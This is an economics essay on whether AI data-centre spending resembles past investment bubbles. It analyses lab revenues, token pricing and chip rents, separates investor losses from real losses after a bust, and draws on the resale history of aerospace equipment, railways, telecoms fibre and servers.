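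Cloud companies can count AI labs' commitments to use computing as future orders, and so have a reason to build more and order chips. Wachter and Wachter, for example, base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 capital spending, $285 billion, partly on computing that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to use.

This deal is less circular than it looks. Amazon's money, even if all of it arrives, would cover less than a third of the $100 billion, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue covered 97% of its operating expenses. Labs relied more on investors a few years ago, when they had few customers, and would do so again if sales stalled. According to PitchBook (2026), Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest shareholders and also its largest revenue counterparties, so if either pulled back, Anthropic would lose sales and funding together.

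Double counting also happens in ordinary sales, where no supplier invests in its customer. If an insurer pays a lab $10, the lab pays a cloud company $6 and the cloud company pays a chip maker $4, the three firms report total sales of $20, but the insurer has paid only $10. Some large forecasts of AI revenue probably include this double counting. Pringle reports that the bank UBS expects more than $3.1 trillion in 2030 after six years of 30% annual growth. That implies about $640 billion in 2024, when the labs' sales were only a few billion dollars. UBS must be counting far more than what final customers pay for AI, so its forecast can't be compared with Apollo's requirement.

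### More tokens, lower prices

People who think the spending is justified reply that customers outside the circle are paying more every month. EconoTimes reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, and about 250 brought at least $10 million. Some of those customers are start-ups that depend on venture capital, but insurers, banks and software firms can pay without money from AI investors.

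Growth has also been fast enough so far. Anthropic's $81 billion run rate in October was about a fifth higher than its average pace in the third quarter. That is growth of around 30% a quarter, or nearly threefold a year. It is slower than before but still above the 2.3 to 2.6 times a year that Apollo's path requires. Sustaining that growth will be harder. Bain estimates that existing applications could bring in $1.2–1.8 trillion a year, according to Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031*, so most of Bain's $6 trillion would have to come from products that barely exist yet, such as robots.

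Figures for November 2026 contain evidence both for and against a bubble. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), customers used 79% more paid tokens than in October, but the average price per token fell by 39%. Total spending rose by only 8%, compared with 40% in October.

The average price could have fallen without sellers cutting their prices. Suppose customers bought 100 tokens in October at $1 each. In November they buy the same 100 at the same price, and another 79 from a cheaper model at 10 cents each. Spending rises from $100 to about $108 and the average price falls by about 40%, almost exactly as in the real figures. Use of two low-cost Chinese models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, did increase. Sellers are also cutting prices. Anthropic told investors that cheaper new models and contract discounts reduced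 its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, around 3.5% of the third quarter's sales.

Either explanation makes revenue harder to forecast from usage. Telecoms builders overestimated traffic, but AI builders could be right about the number of tokens and still be wrong about what people will pay for them. Still, even the disappointing month's 8% growth compounds to about 2.5 times a year, which is what Apollo's path needs. One month is also a short record, and October's 40% was so far above Anthropic's own growth that these figures probably don't represent the labs' large contracts very well.

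Monthly rents for AI chips outside the hyperscalers rose in the same month, by 4.4% for Nvidia's A100 from 2020, 6.7% for the newer H100, and 10.9% for the B200, which is newer still. If the industry had too much capacity, owners would be cutting rents to fill idle machines, so the increases are good evidence against overbuilding so far. They are also bad for labs, which paid more for computing while the average token sold for less.

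Van Nieuwerburgh accepts that a shortage can keep prices attractive today, but says "it cannot establish what pricing will look like after today's construction pipeline opens". A surplus would probably appear first in chip rents, because a cloud company can hide a half-empty data centre for a while, but a neocloud with a loan to repay has to find a tenant.

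## How resale after a bust changes the loss

If that neocloud never finds a tenant and stops paying its lender, its chips will still work. The lender will probably seize and sell them, and the buyer may run them for years. The neocloud's investors lose their money, but the buyer gets working chips cheaply, so part of the investors' loss is the buyer's gain. Investors' total losses in a bust can therefore overstate the loss to the economy as a whole, sometimes by a lot.

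### Investor loss, real loss and transfer

Suppose a company spends 100 on an asset, such as a building full of chips or a stretch of railway. The asset earns 15 after running costs, then demand collapses and the company sells it for 20. The investor loss is what the first investors spent, minus what the asset earned them and its sale price. Here that is 100 − 15 − 20 = 65.

The second owner is whoever buys an asset after its first owner fails or gives it up. Suppose the second owner runs this one until it wears out, and it produces 55 of value, again after running costs. Some of the 55 goes to the second owner and the rest to customers, who may pay less for the service than it is worth to them. After subtracting the 20 paid for the asset, they gain 35 between them. This 35 is the transfer, the part of the investor loss that becomes a gain for the second owner or its customers.

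The real loss is the resources spent on the asset, minus the value of everything it produces for all its owners and users. That is 100 − 15 − 55 = 30. In general,

investor loss = real loss + transfer,

and here 65 = 30 + 35. The equation always balances, because the resale price (what a buyer actually pays for a used asset) lowers the investor loss and the transfer by the same amount and has no place in the real loss.

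| What happens after the bust | Resale price | Later value | Investor loss | Transfer | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers use it for years | 20 | 55 | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Same use, better price | 40 | 55 | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| It soon becomes outdated | 20 | 25 | 65 | 5 | 60 |
| The buyer overpaid | 20 | 10 | 65 | −10 | 75 |
| Nobody can run it | 0 | 0 | 85 | 0 | 85 |

In the top two rows the asset does the same work, and the higher price only moves 20 from the second owner to the first investors. The resale price therefore affects how the loss is divided, while continued use reduces the loss itself. The three rows with a price of 20 all have an investor loss of 65, but their real losses range from 30 to 75, so the real loss can't be worked out from the investors' loss alone.

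The example leaves out any gains customers made before the bust. The office that saves $1,000 a month with a $30 AI assistant is receiving part of the transfer, at the expense of the lab's funders. Counting such gains would make the real loss smaller. The example also assumes the buyer receives the 55 at once, though that may take years.

Headlines after a bust usually report falls in share prices, which are another kind of loss. When a share drops from $200 to $125, its owner is $75 poorer, but the company's data centres still run, and whoever sold the share at $200 keeps the money. The drop doesn't use up any steel or electricity, though it may reflect a real loss to come, as the fall in chip shares in the autumn of 2026 may have done.

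A cheap sale can keep an asset in use because the second owner needs much less revenue than the first. In the earlier example, a company that spent $100 billion on data centres needed about $39 billion of revenue a year, including $19.4 billion for running costs. Someone who bought the same data centres, still new, for $20 billion would need only about $23 billion a year, and could cut prices by two-fifths and still earn a 10% return. But if customers will pay less than $19.4 billion a year, even an owner who got the data centres for nothing would do better to switch them off, unless running costs can also come down.

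### Why the natural buyers are short of money

The resale price affects the real loss indirectly, because bidding decides who gets the asset. The company that could make the most of a failed airline's planes is usually another airline. Shleifer and Vishny pointed out in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992) that when an airline fails because the whole industry is in trouble, the other airlines probably have weak profits and debts of their own, and banks won't lend them more. An outsider with cash may then buy the planes, but it will pay less because it knows less about running them. The result is a fire sale, a forced sale at a price below the asset's value in use because the natural buyers are short of money too.

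Suppose the asset in the example would produce 55 for a rival company and only 25 for an outsider. If the rival can raise only 20, the outsider wins the auction with a bid of just over 20, and the real loss is 60 instead of 30. If the outsider would get only 15 from the asset, the rival wins with a bid of just over 15. The first investors then recover even less, but the real loss is still 30. A fire sale always hurts the seller, but it adds to the real loss only when the asset goes to a less productive owner or stands idle while buyers look for money.

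Evidence from bankruptcies supports the theory. *Does industry-wide distress affect defaulted firms?* reports that lenders recovered less from defaulted companies when the whole industry was in distress and the surviving companies were short of cash. The effect was stronger where other industries could not easily use the assets. A bad economy alone does not easily explain this pattern, because it would reduce recoveries whether or not the survivors had cash.

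Debt makes this worse. Welch and colleagues (2021) note in *Asset Redeployability* that when companies across an industry borrow more, more of them will have to sell the same kind of asset at the same time, and fewer will have the money to buy. One neocloud's loan therefore lowers what another's chips would fetch in a bust, but the borrower has little reason to worry about that effect.

The natural buyers of used AI chips are the hyperscalers, the labs and other neoclouds, all of which depend on the same demand for AI. The hyperscalers are best placed to buy because their older businesses make money, but a hyperscaler that has just ordered too many chips has little use for more.

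### Machines from three aerospace plants

Asset specificity is how much value an asset loses when it moves to another use or another owner. Ramey and Shapiro (2001), in *Displaced Capital*, measured it at three large aerospace plants in southern California that wound down in the 1990s. American military spending on aerospace more than tripled between 1977 and 1988, then fell back to its 1977 level by 1995 as the Cold War ended. The plants suited the study because they closed for lack of orders and their machines were in good condition.

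Ramey and Shapiro obtained confidential records of more than 20,000 lots, from cutting machines to cafeteria chairs, which sold for $18.7 million in total. For 127 of the more expensive items, all from one plant, they also had the original price and purchase date. They adjusted the original price for inflation and the machine's age. The equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of that adjusted price.

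Since the adjustment already allows for age, the 72-cent loss comes mostly from the resale itself. Losses were largest for the most specialised equipment. By their estimates, a forklift bought for $100,000 and resold immediately would fetch about $59,000. At the same purchase price, an ordinary machine tool would fetch $38,000, and a profiler, a machine at least 75 feet long that cuts sections of wing and fuselage, would fetch $17,000. They also cite a newspaper report of a profiler that cost $5 million new and sold for $2,500.

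A buyer from another industry often has no use for the features that made an asset expensive. Ramey and Shapiro give two examples. One company bought an aerospace wind tunnel that could produce winds of 270 miles an hour and rented it out for $900 an hour, partly to bicycle helmet designers, most of whom needed only gentle winds. The economics department at the University of California, Riverside, occupied a converted motel with a shower in every office and a swimming pool, neither of which had an obvious use in research.

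Other aerospace companies bought 24% of the equipment by value, although the industry accounted for less than 1% of American equipment spending. They paid about 40% more than outsiders did for comparable items, and about twice as much for the newest machine tools. The industry already had far too many machines, so the gap would probably have been larger in normal times.

The sellers' finances also mattered, much as Shleifer and Vishny would predict. One plant's owner had plenty of cash and spent four months finding buyers privately before auctioning what was left. Aerospace companies bought 32% of that plant's equipment. Another plant's heavily indebted owner went straight to public auctions, and aerospace companies bought only 4.6% of the equipment. The plants had similar equipment, so Ramey and Shapiro attribute the difference to how long each owner could wait to sell.

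Most of the 72 cents missing from each dollar was probably a real loss rather than a gain to the buyers. The country had machines for building warplanes that it no longer wanted to build. The auctioneers told Ramey and Shapiro that most of the larger items had several bidders, and competition pushes the price towards what a machine is worth to the bidders. Buyers also paid the auctioneer a fee and the cost of moving and installing the machine. A large transfer to buyers needs a shortage of bidders, customers who get more than they pay for, or a later rise in demand that nobody expected at the time of the sale.

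Selling also took a long time. At the plant with the best records, production fell by about 75% over the four years or so before the sale, so many machines must have been idle. One of the plants had earlier run at very low levels for almost a decade without selling any of its machines. Ramey and Shapiro think that may have been sensible, since an owner who would lose most of a machine's value by selling it has good reason to wait for orders to return. Waiting loses more money with assets that age quickly, such as computers, than with milling machines, which are nearly as good after three idle years.

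Used aircraft, by contrast, showed a loss of about 3% beyond normal ageing, which is indistinguishable from zero. The economist Todd Pulvino estimated this for Ramey and Shapiro, using a similar model and data on 391 sales by airlines between 1978 and 1991. Planes can be flown to the buyer, and many airlines can use the same type of plane. But air travel was growing in those years while aerospace manufacturing was shrinking, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the planes and how much from market conditions.

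### What bankrupt companies' assets would fetch

Three plants in one region can't represent a whole economy. *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* (Kermani and Ma, 2022) covers 48 industries, using estimates that companies must file under American bankruptcy law. A company that reorganises under Chapter 11 keeps operating while it renegotiates its debts, but it must tell the court what its assets would fetch if it closed and sold everything, usually over six months to a year. Specialist appraisers often produce these estimates after inspecting the sites. Kermani and Ma collected about 400 estimates filed between 2000 and 2018 and divided each by the asset's value in the company's accounts, which is its cost less depreciation.

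| Industry | Estimated recovery on plant and equipment |
|---|---|
| Transport services | 62% |
| Airlines | 51% |
| Electricity and gas | 50% |
| Steel and other basic metals | 43% |
| Average of all industries | 35% |
| Business services, including data processing | 31% |
| Communications | 24% |
| Restaurants | 19% |

A company in Chapter 11 might want a low estimate, since it has to persuade the court that closing down would be worse. To check for this, Kermani and Ma compared their estimates with real sales. Their figure for aerospace machinery is 32%, close to Ramey and Shapiro's 28%, and their method implies about 60% for construction equipment, against 55% in actual auctions. Their figure for steel and other basic metals is 38%, slightly higher than for transport equipment, the group that includes aerospace. This casts doubt on the view of an auction expert who told Ramey and Shapiro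 that aerospace equipment was about the easiest to resell and steel equipment among the hardest.

Three physical properties account for nearly 40% of the variation between industries in recovery rates: how much the equipment costs to move, how much design work went into customising it, and how fast it wears out. Customisation matters by far the most. In Kermani and Ma's model, removing it would raise the average recovery rate by 58 percentage points, compared with 12 points for free transport and 11 for equipment that never wore out. A data centre's chips are light and fairly standard but lose value quickly, while its building lasts for decades but can't be moved.

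The state of the industry had only a mild effect. When an industry's sales growth was ten percentage points higher, recoveries were about 1.5 points higher, and when its ratio of debt to assets was ten points higher, recoveries were about two points lower. Both effects are in the direction Shleifer and Vishny's theory predicts, but they are small compared with the differences between industries. The appraisers assumed an orderly sale, so their figures may not reflect the worst of a panic. But Kermani and Ma found effects of a similar size in more than 80,000 auctions of construction equipment between 1994 and 2013, a period that includes the American housing crash. The type of asset therefore seems to matter more than the timing of the sale, at least in busts of the size their data cover.

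Their figures for intangible assets, such as patents and software, are more doubtful. Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026), in *Intangible Asset Specificity*, reexamined the data and argue that the recoveries look high because they include money from assets that never appeared in the companies' accounts. This affects an AI lab, whose main assets are its models and software, much more than a company that owns chips.

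All these figures are for assets sold separately. When the chemicals company Lyondell was in bankruptcy, its plants had a book value of $9.4 billion and an estimated sale value of $1.6 billion, or 17 cents per dollar. But Lyondell came out of Chapter 11 as a working company. For the median company in Kermani and Ma's bankruptcy sample, the separate assets would have fetched about half of what the business was worth as a going concern, compared with about a third for ordinary listed companies.

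Often the best way to keep an asset in use is not to sell it separately. Lenders can instead swap their loans for shares and become the owners, while the same staff run the same machines. The old shareholders may lose everything and the lenders may lose a lot, but the real loss can be much smaller than in an auction.

### When cheap used assets deepen a slump

The analysis so far has counted all later use of the equipment as a gain. But a company that buys a rival's used equipment usually doesn't buy new equipment, so the people who would have made the new equipment lose income.

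Economists have argued about this since at least the 1930s. Friedrich Hayek and other economists of the Austrian school saw a recession as the period in which an economy works off its earlier mistakes, and thought that government spending would only drag it out. John Maynard Keynes and his followers saw a recession as a shortage of spending that governments ought to fill. Rognlie, Shleifer and Simsek (2018), in *Investment Hangover and the Great Recession*, built a model in which a mistake of Hayek's kind causes a shortage of Keynes's kind. They had houses in mind, though they say that it also fits railways and other long-lived assets. It works like this:

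1. The economy starts with more houses than people want, so builders put up fewer new ones until the extra houses have worn out.
2. Spending on building falls, and the central bank cuts interest rates to make up for it.
3. Lower rates encourage other companies to invest and households to spend. If rates fall far enough, these take up the slack and there is no recession.
4. Rates can't fall much below zero, because people would hold cash instead. If the overbuilding was too large for a zero rate to offset, total spending drops and people lose their jobs.
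5. With fewer sales, other companies need fewer machines, so their investment falls as well. It recovers first, while house building stays low for years.

Rognlie and colleagues then applied the model to the United States after 2007, using an estimate of 3.4 million surplus homes, worth about $480 billion, or around 4% of output. The surplus explained much of what happened to housing, but the model produced a recession only after they added two other shocks: a rise in the return investors demanded for taking risk and a cut in household spending as people paid down debt. Overbuilding seems to have mattered more for how long the slump lasted. House building accounted for about a quarter of the shortfall in output in 2009 and more than half by 2012.

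A glut of chips would clear faster than a glut of houses, because chips don't last as long. Suppose an economy needs 100 units of something and has 110. If 3% wear out each year, as with houses, builders have no orders for about three years. If the asset lasts six years, about 18 units need replacing each year and the surplus is gone in about seven months. Production falls short by the same ten units either way, but with chips this happens within months, and the fall from normal output is much steeper.

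Two things would soften the effect on the United States. It imports much of the equipment, so a good part of the lost work would be abroad. Interest rates were also well above zero in late 2026, so the central bank had room to cut them unless inflation prevented it.

Rognlie and colleagues think that in a severe slump the government should encourage even the kind of building there is already too much of, because workers would otherwise be idle and a house built too early will still be useful later. The second reason depends on the asset lasting, so it applies to power lines and perhaps to data centre buildings, but hardly to chips. They also favour restraining investment during a boom, because companies don't take into account the slump that a surplus can cause.

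Beaudry, Galizia and Portier (2014), in *Reconciling Hayek's and Keynes Views of Recessions*, get a similar result through a different mechanism. In their model, people who already own plenty of houses and cars buy less, so companies hire fewer workers. Everyone then worries more about losing a job and saves more, which reduces spending again. Stimulus delays the adjustment, as Hayek's side says, but some can still be worthwhile. In the published version (2018), they stress that this happens even though prices are free to move, whereas Rognlie and colleagues rely on prices that don't adjust.

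The economist Iván Werning discussed the 2014 version at a conference and doubted how general it was. Werning (2014) argued that the spiral depends on an interest rate that doesn't respond, and that a central bank could prevent it by cutting rates. In the paper, special assumptions about how workers and employers find each other keep the rate constant, and under some other assumptions people who own more goods spend more instead of less. Werning also suggested that better unemployment insurance would deal with the fear that drives the spiral.

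Hayek's admirers objected that the paper cites nothing by Hayek or Keynes and shows only a cursory knowledge of the Austrian school (Mises Wire, *Mainstream Macroeconomists Grapple with Hayek and Keynes*). That may be a fair criticism of the paper's title, but it doesn't affect the model. Werning's objection is more serious, and it applies to Rognlie and colleagues' model too, since their recession also happens only when interest rates can't fall far enough.

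Suppose that 40 of the 55 in the example comes from not having to build a new asset. That saving is worth the full 40 only if the people and materials that would have built it are used for something else. If half of them stand idle, the saving is worth 20, the later value drops from 55 to 35, and the real loss rises from 30 to 50. The second owner makes the same profit either way, so the difference wouldn't be visible in the resale market.

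### A near-worthless sale and a subsidised one

Some assets, such as fibre-optic cables and railways, have sold for almost nothing and then worked for decades. Suppose the asset that cost 100 and earned 15 sells for only 2, and then produces 5 a year for 30 years. The investors lose 83. Before discounting, the 30 years of use add up to 150, which would put the economy 65 ahead.

But 5 in the thirtieth year is worth much less than 5 now. If people could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the whole stream was worth about 77 at the time of the sale, and the real loss is 8. At 10% it was worth about 47, and the real loss is 38. In both cases most of the investors' loss of 83 is a transfer, and the investment was still a mistake, though a small one at 5%. If everybody uses a technology thirty years later, the investment in it may have paid off, or it may just have lost less than it seemed to.

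The price of 2 wasn't necessarily irrational, because buyers can't pay for uses that nobody has thought of yet. Ramey and Shapiro found that a few machines nearly 50 years old sold for a large fraction of their original price. Only aircraft makers had used these machines at first, but other manufacturers later started using them, and by the 1990s nobody made them any more.

The opposite case is an asset that sells well only because of a subsidy. Suppose the government promises 50 to whoever keeps a failed data centre running, so a buyer pays 60 for it, although it will produce only 25 of value. The investors lose 25, which looks like a mild bust. The buyer receives 25 plus the 50 subsidy and so gains 15, while taxpayers lose 50. The real loss is the 100 invested minus the 15 of value produced before the sale and the 25 produced after it, which is 60, the same as without the subsidy. The identity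 still balances if the transfer includes taxpayers, because the buyer's 15 minus the taxpayers' 50 is −35, and 60 − 35 = 25.

A subsidy could still be a good idea if the data centre provides value that its customers don't pay for, such as cheap computing for medical research. That value should be counted along with the 25. But a subsidy can also keep an asset running when it ought to close. If the data centre costs 30 a year to run and gives its users 20 of value in total, every extra year adds 10 to the real loss, even though the building is busy and its resale price is high.

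## What became of the assets in earlier busts

Railways, fibre-optic cables, servers and a satellite telephone network all went through busts between the 1840s and 2002, and their first investors nearly always did badly. What happened to the assets afterwards varied much more, depending on how long they lasted, what they cost to run and who else had a use for them.

### British railways in the 1840s

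Yearly figures in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) add up to about £158 million of railway spending in Britain from 1845 to 1850. That was 4.6% of GDP over the six years and 7.3% in the peak year, 1847. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) uses a slightly lower estimate of 6.7% for 1847. On either figure, railway spending was a larger share of GDP than the average of 3.63% a year that Van Nieuwerburgh expects for AI.

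Railway share prices fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Dividends reached 7.0% of invested capital in 1847 and fell to 2.7% by the end of 1850. The novelist Charlotte Brontë's shares in the York and North Midland Railway, which had once traded at £120, were worth £20 by late 1849.

Odlyzko traces the losses largely to errors in the companies' plans. Construction cost about 50% more than projected, running costs took half of revenue instead of 40%, and revenue was 30–40% below forecast. Suppose a company expected to spend £100 on a line and earn a profit of £7 a year, about the return in the official projections. With running costs at 40% of revenue, it needed revenue of about £11.70 a year. In practice it would have spent £150, taken in about £7.60 a year and kept half of that, a return of 2.5%, which is close to the dividends shareholders were getting in 1850.

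Odlyzko (2012) argues in *The Railway Mania* that fraud hid the railways' poor returns for a while but did not cause them. Fraud is the more popular explanation, mostly because of George Hudson, who stole from his shareholders and falsified accounts. The East Anglian Railway is an extreme example of bad planning. Its promoters told Parliament that they would build 87 miles for £764,400, but by the end of 1848 they had spent £1,247,382 on 68 miles. In 1855, well after the crisis, its revenue was still only half the original forecast.

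Few of these railways went through a forced sale, because most of their money came from shareholders, who can't demand it back. Ownership changed mainly through mergers and leases. The average established company grew from 36 miles of line in 1843 to 153 miles in 1850, partly by building and partly by absorbing others. A large company often took over a smaller one by guaranteeing its shareholders a fixed dividend. When revenue disappointed, the smaller company's shareholders still got their dividend and the larger company's ordinary shareholders bore the loss, so it was often the buyers who had overpaid.

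Companies also kept building long after investors had lost faith, spending £13.1 million in 1850, the same as in 1845. Finishing a partly built line could still make financial sense. If a line had already used up £100 of its £150 cost and would earn £3.80 a year once open, the remaining £50 would earn 7.6%. Stopping would have saved the £50 but left the country with an unusable line.

Railway lines were easier to abandon before construction began. Parliament authorised about 9,800 miles between 1844 and 1848, but the network grew by only about 5,300 miles between 1843 and 1852, so much of the overbuilding that investors had promised to pay for in 1845 never happened. Backers of the unbuilt lines paid lawyers' and surveyors' fees, but the projects used very little iron or labour.

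Traffic took about a decade to fill what the companies did build.

| Year | Miles open | Total revenue | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,441 | £6.1m | £2,499 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | £9.8m | £1,833 |
| 1852 | 7,336 | £15.0m | £2,045 |
| 1856 | 8,707 | £22.0m | £2,527 |
| 1860 | 10,433 | £26.4m | £2,530 |

Revenue per mile on British railways returned to its 1845 level in 1856. By then the network was more than three times as long, so the new lines had found plenty of customers. But Odlyzko estimates that investors at the height of the boom had expected total revenue of about £60 million by 1850–52, four times what the railways earned.

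### Busy lines that nobody needed

Odlyzko told Transformer that the railway companies used nearly all the lines they finished, because revenue covered the running expenses. But covering coal and wages is weak evidence that a line was useful, because a line could do that by taking passengers from another that would have carried them almost as well.

Campbell and Turner measured how often railway passengers had an alternative route. Using the timetables of 1843 and 1850, they computed the shortest route between every pair of stations, then removed one stretch of track at a time and checked whether passengers could still make the journey by rail. The share of stretches with no alternative fell from 67% in 1843 to 29% in 1850. Where there was an alternative, the typical detour shrank from 22% of the journey to 9% on the older lines. For instance, the direct line from London to Southampton was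 80 miles long, and by 1850 a traveller could also go by way of Basingstoke, mostly on the Great Western, in 88 miles.

A duplicate railway line mostly moves revenue from one company's shareholders to another's. The country gains from shorter journeys, any new traffic from places along the way, and the extra trips people take because competition has lowered fares. Fares did fall for every class of passenger. But companies often built duplicate lines mainly to stop rivals from building them first, and the returns could be very poor. Campbell and Turner cite an estimate that in 1850 the York and North Midland earned 10.1% on the lines it had before the boom and −0.3% on the ones it added.

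Estimates of the money wasted in building Britain's railways mostly come to about 25%. The historian Mark Casson redesigned the whole British network as it stood in 1914 and found that 13,000 miles could have given much the same service as the actual 20,000, for about 25% less construction money (Odlyzko 2016, *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*). Experts in the 1850s made similar guesses. Samuel Laing, who chaired a railway company, thought companies had wasted 25% of the money, while the engineer Robert Stephenson said 14–18% and later raised his figure to about 25%.

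One cause was a fashion for "direct lines", which ran as straight as possible between big cities and bypassed the towns along the way. Passengers mostly made short trips, but railway promoters had believed that most would travel from one end to the other. The Manchester and Leeds Railway expected an average journey of 31 miles, but the actual average was 14.

William Quinn blames the bubble for the bad layout. He told Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, that paying for railways this way, instead of through central planning as in much of Europe, has caused problems up to the present day. Neither he nor Odlyzko thinks the waste was small, but Odlyzko doubts that British planners would have done better, since the prime minister, Robert Peel, was one of the keenest supporters of direct lines.

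If a quarter of the money was wasted, the other three-quarters still bought a network that people used, which suggests the real loss was far smaller than the fall in share prices. In *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, McCartney (2024) blames the established railways for starting the expansion but still calls the network "socially beneficial". However, Casson's figure measures only how much more cheaply Britain could have had the same service, and some thinly used rural lines may not have been worth even the lower price.

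### American railways under the courts

The United States built railways with much more borrowed money, so its busts led to court proceedings for insolvent companies. Its network grew from about 35,000 miles in 1865 to about 70,000 in 1873, the year of the financial panic. Over the next three years, companies defaulted on about a third of all American corporate bonds by value, most of which were railway bonds. In December 1893, during another bust, the business weekly Bradstreet's estimated that receivers, the officials whom courts appoint to run insolvent companies, controlled railways with 24% of the country's mileage and 20% of its railway bonds.

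The trains mostly kept running. A typical case went like this:

1. The company could not pay its interest. A judge appointed a receiver, often one of the existing managers, and stopped lenders from seizing the track.
2. The receiver borrowed new money for wages, coal and repairs. Lenders agreed because the court let them be repaid before the holders of the old bonds.
3. A committee of bondholders agreed to swap the old bonds for new ones with lower interest, plus shares. Old shareholders usually had to pay in cash if they wanted to keep a stake.
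4. The court auctioned the railway. The committee could bid with its old bonds instead of cash, so it normally won, and the bondholders owned a railway with smaller debts.

Tufano (1997), in *Business Failure, Judicial Intervention, and Financial Innovation*, treats these devices as inventions of judges and financiers faced with a new problem. *The people's welfare and the origins of corporate reorganization* (2012) dates them earlier than most histories do. For decades before the Wabash receivership of 1884, judges had been forcing creditors to accept worse terms, on the principle that courts should not protect private contracts at the public's expense.

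The auction price meant little, because the winners were paying with bonds they already owned. But selling the railway in pieces would probably have been much worse. Track is worth very little apart from its route, and American railways used several different gauges (the distance between the rails), so only some companies could run one another's engines and cars. Benmelech found in *Asset Salability and Debt Maturity* that the number of potential users for a railway's cars and track helped explain how much it had borrowed and for how long. Waves of receiverships reduced that potential demand further, as Shleifer and Vishny's theory of fire sales would predict.

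The Northern Pacific, a railway meant to link the Great Lakes to the Pacific coast, went bankrupt in 1875 with several hundred miles built and a gap of well over a thousand miles in the middle. Its bondholders became shareholders and waited eight years for the line to be completed in 1883. The company went bankrupt again in 1893, and J. P. Morgan's bank helped to reorganise it in 1896.

By the early twentieth century, American railways had too little capacity, and shippers complained that they could not get enough cars. The railways' revenue rose from $1.3 billion in 1899 to $2.3 billion in 1906, and their income after running costs rose from $605 million to $1,046 million. Much of the recovery came from the growth of the whole economy, but the railways were able to benefit because courts had kept the lines running through the 1890s.

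Solvent railways also complained that the bankrupt lines that stayed open were ruining them too, because a railway that had stopped paying interest could cut its fares almost to its running costs. A bankruptcy that saves one company's assets can therefore delay the closure of lines that the industry doesn't need.

### Telecoms from 1996 to 2002

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the telecoms boom to changes in technology and regulation that made forecasts highly uncertain, and the forecasts turned out to be badly wrong. The long-distance fibre networks cost less than people tend to remember. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) puts their total cost at over $100 billion, or around 1% of one year's GDP, spent over half a decade. Van Nieuwerburgh's much larger figure for the boom, an average of 0.8% of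 GDP every year, covers telecoms more broadly.

Investors lost far more than companies had spent on fibre. Noam (2006) estimates that telecoms shares lost $4 trillion in value worldwide and that the industry's debts were more than $1 trillion. Shares in Level 3, a fibre company that had been spending about $110 million a week on its network, fell by 95%. Many of its rivals went bankrupt, though Level 3 did not.

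Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific and across several continents, was among the largest failures. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, listing assets of $22.4 billion and debts of $12.4 billion. Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong and the state-owned Singapore Technologies Telemedia offered $750 million for 79% of it, which valued the whole company at about $950 million. By August the price had fallen to $250 million for 61.5%, or about $400 million for the whole. American officials worried about foreign control of the cables, and Hutchison withdrew. Singapore Technologies Telemedia completed the purchase alone in December 2003.

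The final price was less than 2% of the $22.4 billion in assets that Global Crossing had listed. This exaggerates the discount, because part of that total was the premium the company had paid for other businesses in the boom. It still looks like a fire sale, because the companies best able to use the cables were other long-distance carriers, and two of them, WorldCom and Williams Communications, went bankrupt in the same year.

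The cables went on carrying traffic under their new owner, but Global Crossing lost money in most of the following years. In 2011 Level 3 bought it for about $3 billion, including $1.1 billion of debt. That was well below what the network had cost. The Singaporean owner made a decent gain after waiting eight years and lending some more money, but the investors of the 1990s got almost nothing.

Most of the fibre in the ground went unused in those years. The research firm TeleGeography estimated in 2002 that carriers were using only 2.7% of American long-distance fibre. This is probably the most quoted statistic of the bust, and it makes the waste look worse than it was, because digging the trench costs far more than the glass. If a mile of trench costs $100,000 and each strand of fibre adds $100, a company pays $110,000 to lay 100 strands and $100,300 to lay three. The extra $9,700 guards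 against having to dig again, and if the company uses only three of its 100 strands, it has still wasted less than a tenth of its money.

Technology also made many of the spare strands unnecessary. In the late 1990s engineers learned to send many colours of light down one strand, each carrying its own signal, so a carrier that needed more capacity could change the equipment at the ends instead of using another strand.

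Digging the same trench several times was more wasteful, because the first cable down a street connects its buildings to the network, while a fourth adds little except competition. Gerena quotes a telecoms consultant in Washington, DC, who saw companies laying fibre beside cable that others had laid the month before. The city's mayor eventually ordered the digging to stop.

The glut made bandwidth very cheap. The wholesale price of an internet connection fell from about $675 a month per megabit per second in 2000 to $120 in 2003 and $5 in 2010, according to William Norton, an internet engineer who collected such prices. If traffic doubled each year from 2000 to 2003, it grew eightfold while the price fell by 82%, so sellers' revenue rose by only about 40%. Between 2003 and 2010, traffic would have had to grow 24-fold to keep revenue level.

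Much of the investors' money reached customers through falling prices. Video sites such as YouTube, which began in 2005, could hardly have offered their service for free at the prices of 2000. But the bust caused only part of the fall. Norton's prices were already dropping by about 25% a year between 1998 and 2000, and at that rate the price would have been about $285 in 2003. The actual price was less than half that, and the difference is a rough estimate of the glut's effect.

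Much of the fibre stayed unused for more than a decade, until video streaming used a large part of the surplus in the early 2010s. Discounted at 8% a year, a dollar of benefit that arrives ten years late is worth 46 cents. But the ducts were still in good condition when the traffic arrived, so the carriers did not have to dig up the streets again.

### Servers, switches and satellites

The same bust left behind a great deal of equipment that would have become obsolete if left unused for ten years. Failed internet and telephone companies sold servers, routers and switches through auctions, dealers and eBay. Smaller companies, universities and hobbyists bought them and used them at once.

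The equipment was losing value quickly even without a bust. If the amount of computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a three-year-old server competes with new machines that do the same work for about 35% of its original price. The older machine also uses more space and electricity, so buyers will pay even less. Some suppliers made resale harder. Cisco, the largest maker of routers, did not let owners transfer the software licence with the machine, so a buyer who wanted support had to pay Cisco for a new licence.

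Reliable resale prices are scarce because most sales were private or too small for anyone to record. Kermani and Ma's low recovery estimate for communications companies suggests that sellers got little for their equipment.

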